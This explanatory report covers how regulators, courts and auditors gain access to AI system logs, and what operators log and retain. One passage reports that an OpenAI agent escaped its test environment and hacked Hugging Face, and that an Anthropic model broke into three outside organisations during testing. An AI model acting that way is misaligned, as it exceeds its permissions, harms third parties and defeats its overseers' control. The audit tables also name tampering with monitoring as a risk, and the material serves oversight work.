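Article 37 covers the yearly independent audits. The company must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and not hamper or unduly influence their work. This route gives a private auditor the deepest access of any in the Act, but the company chooses the auditor.

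Article 40 covers access to data for regulators and researchers. In the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) published, a company must give the Commission, or the regulator of the country where it is established, access to the data needed to check its compliance when either makes a reasoned request. It must also explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tests them. Researchers apply to the national regulator for vetting. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

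After the regulator forwards a vetted researcher's request, the company has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. The research must also contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU or to assessing what the company does about them. A study of whether a company sends messages about self-harm to a safer model would probably qualify, but one user's complaint about one answer would not.

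This route is still largely untested. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them. The procedure for vetted researchers had opened only that October, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well it will work.

Only the Commission can use Articles 69 and 72. Under Article 69, its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records held on any medium, seal rooms, and require staff to explain the company's IT systems and algorithms. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts to help, and oblige the company to retain documents. A separate Commission regulation sets out the procedure for both. The Commission may use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. A company that refuses an inspection or ignores a monitoring order risks a fine of up to 1% of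 its worldwide annual turnover. The fine for breaking the Act's main obligations can reach 6%, so a company with a serious breach to hide might accept the smaller fine.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brought it under these rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. The Commission gave OpenAI four months to comply with the additional obligations, "by January 2027", though PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026. No outside auditor or vetted researcher has yet had time to use the new rights against OpenAI.

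It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the new duties apply to its search function, and that the 159.1 million search users are only some of its users in the EU. Many chats involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

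The traveller's request for a hotel in Lyon is on the clear side of this line because the assistant searched the web to answer it. The records of the queries it sent and the pages it opened should therefore be accessible. The records of a conversation about self-harm that the model answered without searching might not be. But OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that there is a case for counting the chat function as one of these. The Commission also says that it gains investigative powers over the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". That wording could also cover a router or a memory feature that serves conversations both with and without search, but nobody has tested it yet.

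The designation also gives researchers a route to OpenAI's data through the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, this access is subject to safeguards for proportionality, confidentiality and trade secrets. The research group AlgorithmWatch offers a partial precedent. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives unvetted researchers, including those at non-profits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. This right is probably less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most ChatGPT answers appear in private conversations.

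### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has its own rules on access. Three articles matter most here, and none of them gives private auditors or researchers a right to see logs:

- **Article 74** gives national authorities access to the documentation of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to the data used to train and test them. Authorities can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other checks have fallen short. Logs of use come under a separate provision, Article 21. Providers' main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.
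- **Article 91** lets the Commission request documents and any additional information that it needs to assess whether the provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act. The request could include logs, if they are necessary for that assessment.
- **Article 92** lets the Commission evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it received is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access through the API or by other technical means, including access to source code.

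The Commission would have to request records under Article 91 to find out what a product told a particular user six months earlier, because an evaluation under Article 92 shows only how a model behaves when the evaluators test it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives the text of detailed rules that took effect on 10 August, including how companies must provide access and how the Commission selects experts.

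The European Commission's AI Office, which does most of this work, still prefers technical dialogues with companies, which a Commission page describes as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. But The Next Web reported that, even before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led the AI Office to use its new powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained of the first incident that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin,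 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, records of internal testing could be harder to obtain under the Act than records of products in use.

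### Audits and court discovery in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to these powers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, so it is too early to know how many server records the auditors will see.

Someone in a lawsuit already has a stronger tool: discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand records from the other. In federal court, the records must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportional to the needs of the case. Susskind observes that courts treat AI logs like any other electronic records in discovery.

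The most important example is the litigation over OpenAI's use of news articles and books to train its models. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and the case in New York now combines 16 lawsuits. One question is whether ChatGPT reproduces the plaintiffs' work for its users. The plaintiffs can test this with their own prompts, but only OpenAI's logs can show how often ChatGPT has done it for other users.

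In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, by the software developer Willison, these included temporary chats, as well as API outputs that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Willison called this "very worrying", and the order did override choices made by people who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold what it had already saved.

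The two sides then argued over how much of this material the plaintiffs could see. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the news organisations asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had preserved, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

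OpenAI's proposal would have given the plaintiffs less than any query they wrote themselves, because OpenAI would have both chosen the search terms and run the search. A search for the newspaper's name, for instance, would miss an answer that copied an article without naming its source. The proposal would also have removed the conversations with no copying in them, so nobody could have calculated how common copying was.

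OpenAI's main objection was its users' privacy. Wang refused to reconsider the order on 2 December 2025, finding that the logs were relevant and proportional and that the privacy risk was reduced by anonymisation and a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and for what purpose. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both of Wang's orders, citing the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order as protections. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) treats Stein's ruling as a guide to how federal courts now approach such data. But Stein was reviewing Wang's decision with deference, so his conclusion that it was "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" is a weaker endorsement than a fresh finding that Wang had struck the right balance.

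The three protections also differ in strength. Limiting the number of logs protects only the people whose logs are left out. Removing names helps, but a person who describes an illness, an employer and a small town may still be recognisable. The protective order probably matters most, because it binds the people who read the conversations.

Critics turned the privacy argument against OpenAI. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect and keep so much data. This is a fair point about chats that OpenAI chose to store, but not about those it kept only because of the court's order.

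Courts do not always order parties to hand over logs. In an earlier ruling, Wang refused to make The New York Times produce records of its own staff's use of AI. The newspaper would have had to check more than 80,000 log entries for legally privileged material, which Wang estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Susskind reports that Wang also found the entries irrelevant to the central issue. The estimate works out to about a minute per entry, and at that pace the 20 million logs in the later order would take 325,000 hours. An order of that size is practical only if software can do most of the preparation, whereas checking for privilege usually needs a lawyer.

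In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before OpenAI added a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. Records made after such a change may be little use for showing how the system behaved before it, so a preservation request should cover the period before any important change to the product.

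Discovery has serious drawbacks as a way to audit. It is open only to parties in a lawsuit, and a protective order can prevent them from publishing what they find. It is also slow. The Times obtained Stein's ruling about two years after it sued.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit by agreement avoids the courts, but the two sides have to settle how much access is enough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers, each with a different amount of access.

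| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal information; written statements by the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in anything not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
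| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

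Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as very uncertain estimates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they published the scheme in January 2026, auditors had already piloted level 1. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

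The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for an audit based on logs. At level 1, the auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they would probably miss a false statement about routing. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and they check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' outputs.

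The scale fits narrow questions less well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company as a whole, because a company with a well-run flagship product may also have a riskier system that nobody examined. But an auditor testing where the support assistant's router sent flagged messages needs every routing entry for one month, not the model's training data. A few weeks of read access to two or three database tables could support a firmer conclusion about the routing than a much broader audit that only sampled the logs, though that conclusion would not cover the rest of the company.

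### Weighing depth against its risks

The argument for deep access is that evidence can disappear at any filter the company controls. But deep access creates risks for the company and its users, and can bring auditors too close to the company they are judging.

Companies usually object to access on grounds of confidentiality and security, and these objections have some merit. Brundage and colleagues note that several AI companies may use the same auditors, who could carry information from one to another. The log of a safety check is especially sensitive because a list of the harmful messages the check missed would help people evade it. To reduce these risks, auditors can work in a secure room, divide sensitive material so that nobody sees all of it, and accept legal liability for leaks. The published report can also omit confidential details. The Digital Services Act allows this, but the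 company must send the Commission and the national regulator the complete report and explain what it removed.

Companies can also use trade secret objections to delay an audit. Under the Act, a company that asks to change a researcher's request must propose an alternative. This rule is a good model for private agreements because it leads the two sides to negotiate over method when the company might otherwise just refuse.

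Protecting users' privacy needs a different approach, because users take no part in negotiating access. The records an auditor needs depend on the claim being tested. To establish which model answered, an auditor needs times, model identifiers and correlation identifiers, and can leave the text of the conversations on the company's servers. Testing a claim about how the assistant behaves requires text, but often only for a sample of conversations. An auditor can therefore start with records that contain no text and request conversations only where those records leave a question open. This takes longer, and it can fail if the records without text are wrong, but it exposes far fewer people's conversations.

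The auditor's dependence on the audited company is the hardest risk to remove. The company usually pays the auditor and may decide whether to hire it again. The Digital Services Act bars auditors from selling the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at level 3 and above, though for now level 3 is mostly a plan.

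Access can make an auditor dependent on a company even when the company doesn't pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. An auditor should therefore secure the right to publish before seeing any records, and should keep a list of every request the company refused or narrowed.

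Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite financial auditing standards. Those standards are more cautious, because an auditor who qualifies or disclaims an opinion does not assume that the missing records would have shown wrongdoing. For an AI audit, publishing the list of refusals seems a reasonable compromise, since readers can then draw their own conclusions about a company that withheld, for example, its routing log.

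## What a system must log to be auditable, and how long to keep it

However much access auditors have, they cannot examine an event that the servers never recorded or have since deleted. For example, an operator may hand over its whole routing log and still be unable to show which model answered a message, because the log can lack that field. An audit therefore depends on what the operator chose to record about each request and when it chose to delete that record, and operators often make these choices for reasons unrelated to auditing.

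### The fields of one record

The table shows an invented record from the support assistant. Its operator claims to send at least 99% of messages flagged for self-harm to a safety-tuned model. At 02:14 a customer asks about a late refund and adds that they no longer want to live. The safety-tuned model, "care-3", does not respond in time, so the ordinary model, "general-7", answers.

| Field | Invented entry | Question that fails without it |
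|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | r-7f31 | Which entries belong to this message? |
| Server time | 14 March, 02:14:07 UTC, then a time for each step | Did the checks finish before the customer saw the answer? |
| Model requested | care-3 | Did the system try to use the right model? |
| Model that answered | general-7 | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Versions of system prompt and filters | Prompt 58; self-harm classifier 12; output filter 8 | Which rules applied that night? |
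| Router decision and reason | care-3, score 0.91, limit 0.80; then general-7, timeout after 8 seconds | Was the switch a rule or a fault? |
| Retrieved material | Help page "Refunds", version 41 | What was the answer based on? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Order status, order 5518: "refund pending" | Did the tool or the model make the mistake? |
| Raw output | Answer with a helpline number | What did the model write? |
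| Displayed output | The same answer with the number masked | What did the customer see? |
| Checks that ran | Classifier 12: flagged; abuse check 3: passed; output filter 8: changed text | Did every check run? |
| Human interventions | Staff account 27 sent the number at 08:40 | Did a person step in, and when? |

If the log held only the router's first decision, this message would count towards the operator's 99%, even though the ordinary model answered it. The two output fields are just as important, because the output filter mistook the helpline number in the model's reply for a customer's phone number and masked it. An engineer who read only the raw output would conclude that the assistant had behaved well.

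A correlation identifier has to link the records of a request across retries and calls to other companies. If the operator rents care-3 and a call to it times out, the company that hosts it will have its own code for that call. Unless the operator stores that code too, the host's record of the call will be hard to find. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests a way to join records across companies that won't share their logs. Each company publishes a signed reference to its own entry, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version, and an auditor can confirm the link without reading the rest.

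Each step needs its own timestamp, but server clocks can disagree. Suppose the clock on the server that displays answers is 50 milliseconds behind. A safety check that finished 20 milliseconds before the answer appeared would then seem to have finished 30 milliseconds after it. A sequence number that each step passes to the next avoids this problem.

A log entry that refers to "prompt 58" is useful only if someone can still retrieve that prompt, so the operator should keep every version of its system prompts, filter settings and thresholds, with the dates when each was in use. These records are easy to keep because there are few versions and they contain no customer's words. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing records with an invented bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate the complaint, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt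 templates and settings were live, but in many real deployments that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email threads.

A router should log the values it used as the reason for its decision. An auditor can recompute the decision from "score 0.91, limit 0.80" but has to take the word "safety" on trust. The second reason in the record, the timeout, lets the auditor distinguish a fault from a deliberate rule, such as one that moves traffic to a cheaper model at busy hours.

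The log must include each tool call's arguments and results, because a wrong answer can have several causes. If the assistant had told the customer that the refund was already paid, it might have looked up the wrong order, received the wrong status from the order system, or misread the correct status. An auditor can't tell which of these happened from a log that records only the tool's name.

Many systems write a log entry only when a safety check flags a problem, so a missing entry doesn't show whether the check ran. An operator can avoid this by writing a short entry every time the check runs, with the check's version and result.

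Human interventions include decisions made long before the message arrived. If someone had raised the classifier's limit from 0.80 to 0.95 in February, the message at 02:14 would have gone straight to general-7 without a flag, and nothing in its own record would have looked wrong. The version number has to link to a separate record of who approved the change and why.

### How the proposed designs handle this record

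Several published designs could produce parts of this record, and they differ mostly in the audience they serve.

The OpenTelemetry conventions are meant for engineers and would probably preserve the technical steps best, if the operator also records which model answered and the text of the conversation. The standard requires neither. Every step of a request shares one trace identifier, but engineers commonly store only a sample of their traces to save money. An operator that kept one trace in ten would have about 1,000 traces for its 10,000 flagged messages, which is enough to estimate a percentage but not to investigate a particular complaint. The conventions also don't cover approvals by managers.

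Ojewale and colleagues start from those approvals. Their audit trail covers the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to the handling of incidents, and gives human decisions the same standing as technical events. An "approval" event records who authorised a release and under what conditions, a "risk waiver" records a permitted exception to the usual controls, and an "attestation" records a formal statement, for example that a data licence is in order. All events share a short format with these fields:

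- an event identifier, a time, and the type of event
- the system, and the person or program that acted
- identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment
- a free-form field for details
- two codes that make later changes detectable, and an optional signature

An auditor could use this trail to find out who raised the classifier's limit in February. The message at 02:14 would be harder to investigate, because the shared format has no correlation identifier. Each event and each deployment has its own identifier, but a request and its answer are separate events, and whether anyone can match them depends on what the operator writes in the details field. The suggested events include one for a guardrail (a safety filter) that triggers, but none for a guardrail that runs and lets the message through. An operator could add both the correlation identifier and the missing event, since Ojewale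 and colleagues expect each industry to extend the format with its own required fields. Their example is a profile for high-risk systems that requires approval before a deployment can be completed.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source version in Python. Developers can add it to existing training and serving software with little new code, and staff who don't program can enter approvals through a separate tool. It shows the idea is feasible, but they did not test it with working auditors or in a busy product. They acknowledge that a large deployment can generate millions of records, and that the order of events does not show that one caused another.

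Tallam's five-plane architecture is strongest where an AI agent acts on someone's behalf. Suppose the support assistant could pay refunds. When a customer asks for one, a planning agent passes the task to a refund agent, which calls the payment system. Ordinary access control typically checks only the last caller. Tallam's design checks the whole chain of delegation, in which each agent can hold only part of the authority of the one before it. The reasoning plane decides whether the action may go ahead, and the other four planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. A single evidence record links the decision to what each of those four did.

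Besides allowing or refusing an action, the system can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll it back. A record in this form could show that the agent asked to refund €500 and that the system cut the amount to €50. Speed is not a major obstacle, since the decision itself took less than ten microseconds in Tallam's tests of the core software. But the architecture governs an agent's actions, not a model's text, so it would not cover the missing helpline number.

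The auditability principle agreed in Singapore in 2026 is the broadest of these designs and the least specific. Under it, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Users should be able to inspect what an agent did for them. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records linked. The principle prescribes no format, so two companies could both follow it and produce logs that nobody can compare. A model's written reasoning can help an auditor find the step at which a plan changed, but it doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, so an auditor should treat it as one more output.

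ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, might eventually provide a common format. It sets out common logging capabilities and a model of the information that logs should hold. In 2025 it became a draft international standard, which national standards bodies vote and comment on. A company that claims to follow it should say which version, because drafts can change before publication.

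For the support assistant, the operator could sensibly combine all three designs by logging a full trace for every request, an approval event for every change to a prompt or threshold, and a delegation chain for any action that moves money.

### What developers log in practice

Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied what developers do without such designs. They selected 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub that showed some concern for fairness, privacy, explainability or safety. They searched the code for calls to 20 libraries built for those purposes, compared the results with what the projects logged, and surveyed practitioners.

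The researchers found 5,733 calls, of which 5,120 (89.3%) concerned privacy and 118 (2.1%) concerned fairness. They also read a sample of 382 of the 44,877 issues on the projects' discussion pages, and only 31 (8.1%) concerned any of the principles. Given the sample size, the share among all the issues is probably between about 5% and 11%.

Most importantly for auditors, developers did not log the measurements these libraries can produce. They left out differences in results between groups of people, the two numbers that express how strong a privacy guarantee is (epsilon and delta), and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Developers more often log a model's accuracy and training settings, which help them improve the model but reveal little about how it treats different people.

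Because Foalem and colleagues chose projects that already showed an interest in responsible AI, the average project may well log less. But the call counts are a rough measure, since one library may need many calls for a task that another does in one. The survey is weak evidence because it drew only 22 replies, a response rate of 0.8%. Most importantly, code shared on GitHub is a poor guide to what a large AI company logs on its servers. The study supports the modest conclusion that an auditor should not assume a developer who cares about fairness has kept the figures needed to check it.

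### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, though only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Three provisions matter here:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after its release, and to let the organisation using it watch how it works.
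- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same duty, with the same minimum, on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, and a different period applies if other law, especially data protection law, sets one. If a hospital uses a system that runs on the provider's servers, the hospital may control very few of the logs. Its contract with the provider then largely determines what it can later show an auditor.

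Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It need not contain inputs that led to no match. Leaving them out protects passers-by, but it prevents an auditor from using the log to find out how often the system missed someone. The list also doesn't include the model version.

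For all other high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider decide which fields to log. The European standards bodies have been working on ISO/IEC 24970 with Article 12 in mind. If the Commission formally accepts the finished standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the one for job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The support assistant would probably not be a high-risk system, so its operator could lawfully keep far less than the table above lists, unless another law requires more.

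### The costs of keeping and of deleting

Six months is short compared with how long some harms take to surface. In both hypothetical cases that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the problem appears months after the event. A bank customer learns from the underwriters that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit them, and a hospital notices a pattern of delayed follow-up among patients whose notes an AI system drafted. If the bank deleted its logs after six months and the customer complained in the seventh, the bank could no longer check what its chatbot had told them.

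Saving storage space is seldom a good reason to delete text early. If each of the support assistant's 2,000,000 monthly messages produced 10 kilobytes of records, the total would be 20 gigabytes a month, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agents that read many web pages need more, but even at 500 kilobytes a request, the same traffic would produce one terabyte a month, an ordinary amount for a company of that size.

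The serious risk of keeping logs is to the people recorded in them. A log of the support assistant's flagged messages lists customers in despair along with their account numbers. Thieves may steal it, curious staff may read it, and a court may order the operator to hand it over, as happened with millions of ChatGPT conversations. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs can also become an excuse to monitor workers and users. They recommend that operators prefer metadata (data about a message, such as its time and the model used) to the text itself, and record every access to the log.

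Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose lasts. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of days. Investigating complaints about an AI system can count as such a purpose, but the company has to define it and justify how long it keeps the data. The possibility that the data might be useful one day is not enough. People can ask the company to erase their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

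Deleting logs also benefits an operator whose assistant gave dangerous answers, because nobody can read those answers afterwards. This is easy to overlook because the stated reason for deletion is usually privacy. Privacy may be the true motive, but an auditor can ask when the company last shortened its retention period and what complaints it knew of at the time.

A reasonable way to set the retention period is to estimate how long the harm could take to come to light, and to keep only the records needed to investigate it. A traveller would notice a wrong hotel booking on arrival, while bad mortgage advice may take years to discover.

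### Ways to keep less and still reconstruct events

An operator can keep metadata and delete the text. For the message at 02:14, this would preserve the record that general-7 answered a flagged message, which is the most important fact about the operator's claim, but it would lose the masked helpline number.

Hashes, short codes computed from the text, preserve slightly more. If the customer later produces a copy of the answer, the operator can hash it and compare the two codes. A match is strong evidence that the copy is genuine, but a mismatch proves little because one extra space changes the code completely. If nobody kept the text, it cannot be recovered from the hash. By default, the Python prototype by Ojewale and colleagues stores hashes of requests and responses, and it can also hide the short preview of the text.

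Hashes also protect privacy less than they seem to, because anyone who can guess the text can hash the guess and compare. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that hashes ten million a second would try them all in about 17 minutes. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so that only someone with the key can check a guess. Even then, a hash stored next to an account number is personal data.

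Encryption keeps the whole text but limits who can read it. The operator might encrypt stored conversations and give the key to an outside trustee, who releases it only for an agreed audit or a court order. Destroying the key later makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. But if the operator's engineers hold the key, encryption does little against misuse from inside, and if someone loses it, auditors can no longer read the evidence.

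The OpenTelemetry conventions allow a trace to hold only a reference to the text, which is kept in a separate store with stricter access and an earlier deletion date. This suits an auditor who starts with records that contain no text.

Tiered deletion combines these methods by giving each kind of record its own period. For the support assistant, the tiers might look like this:

| Record | Kept for | What an auditor can still test |
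|---|---|---|
| Full text of all conversations | 30 days | Almost any claim, and single complaints |
| Text of flagged messages and of a random 1% of the rest, with names removed | 1 year | How the assistant usually behaves |
| Times, identifiers, router decisions and check results | 3 years | Which model answered, and how often |
| Prompt versions, thresholds and approvals | The life of the product and some years after | Which rules applied, and who approved them |

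Under this scheme, the operator would keep the text of about 30,000 messages out of nearly 2,000,000 after the first month, or 1.5%. The random sample adds little to the cost and provides much of the value, because nobody could later discover what the classifier had missed if the operator kept only flagged messages. In the invented case, the classifier missed 2,000 messages from people at risk, and a 1% sample would contain about 20 of them. An auditor who found 20 could estimate the total at 2,000, with a plausible range of roughly 1,100 to 2,900. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the classifier misses a substantial share.

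Anthropic's practice of keeping safety scores for longer than the flagged messages themselves is a real example of tiers.

Tiers have weaknesses too. Unflagged conversations outside the sample are deleted after 30 days, so a customer who needs one from two months ago can't get it. Names are easier to remove than other clues to identity. Deletion must also stop in every tier and at every supplier when a preservation request arrives, which is difficult if it runs automatically on several systems. The operator should log the date of each deletion, the rule that applied and the number of entries deleted. Otherwise an auditor who finds a gap can't tell a routine deletion from a lost or removed record. Ojewale and colleagues also want the trail to record the retention policy that applied.

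### The US Justice Department's memorandum

Federal prosecutors in the United States now have instructions to ask about these choices. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes, the internal arrangements by which companies try to prevent and detect crime. The guidance applies to companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". Robinson (2026) explains that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and that the legal definition behind it is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

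In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche directs prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did and what people did around it, including their instructions, decisions, warnings and actions. Prosecutors may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

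Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight, with no employee involved. To give a reliable account of what happened, the company would need the instructions the agent received, its tool calls with their arguments and results, and a record of who allowed it to change prices.

The memorandum says that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular technology, testing method or recordkeeping procedure (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It still matters because prosecutors consider the quality of a compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. A company under investigation may want to argue that its controls worked, which will be hard without records.

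Under the memorandum, prosecutors should ask whether a business's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the particular use, and whether the business kept other evidence. With zero data retention, the model provider does not store its customers' prompts and outputs after processing them, though exceptions vary by provider. Businesses have good reasons to choose it, such as keeping medical or legal documents off another company's servers.

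The last question matters most in practice, because zero data retention binds only the provider. The support assistant's operator could rent care-3 on these terms and still log every prompt and answer on its own servers. It would then have most of the record from 02:14, but not what happened inside the provider's systems, such as the reason for the timeout. If its own log were faulty, there might be no second copy of the text to check it against. A company with zero data retention at the provider and no log of its own has much less to give a prosecutor or anyone else.

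According to Robinson, a finding by prosecutors that a company's controls are deficient does not establish criminal intent under most statutes, and misconduct alone does not prove that a programme was ineffective. Smalley reports that, under the guidance, prosecutors may also credit a programme that devoted appropriate attention and resources to AI even if it failed to prevent an offence. But technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not by themselves count as effective controls, so such an instruction in a system prompt is weak evidence unless logs show how the agent responded to it.

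It is unclear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the points to watch. A firm that serves European customers could have to explain to a US prosecutor why it deleted conversations, and also justify to a European regulator any it kept. Its best protection is probably a retention schedule, written before any dispute, that gives the reason for each period and states what the company keeps in place of the deleted text.

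## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

A retention schedule tells an auditor which records should still exist. The auditor then has to find out whether they do exist and whether they are true. Take the support assistant's message at 02:14, when care-3 timed out and general-7 answered a customer in despair. The record of that message can go wrong in three ways:

- **Someone changes it later.** An employee edits "general-7" to "care-3" before the auditor arrives.
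- **The system never writes it.** The logging server is down at 02:14, and no entry reaches the disk.
- **The system writes a false entry and preserves it perfectly.** The router notes "care-3" when it picks that model, and nothing corrects the entry when general-7 answers instead.

The cryptographic tools behind "tamper-proof" logs protect only against changes made after an entry is written. They can't reveal that the system failed to write an entry, or correct one that was false from the start.

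### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, the system computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code of the entry before it. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues computes the codes with SHA-256, a standard hash function. For the first entry, it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of an earlier code.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that works on the same principle. The rule multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the name of the model that answered, and keeps the last two digits. The chain below starts from 50, and its second entry is the message at 02:14.

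| Entry | Model that answered | Calculation | Code | Code if entry 2 read "care-3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | care-3 | 50 × 7 + 3 = 353 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | general-7 | 53 × 7 + 7 = 378 | 78 | 74 |
| 3 | care-3 | 78 × 7 + 3 = 549 | 49 | 21 |
| 4 | care-3 | 49 × 7 + 3 = 346 | 46 | 50 |

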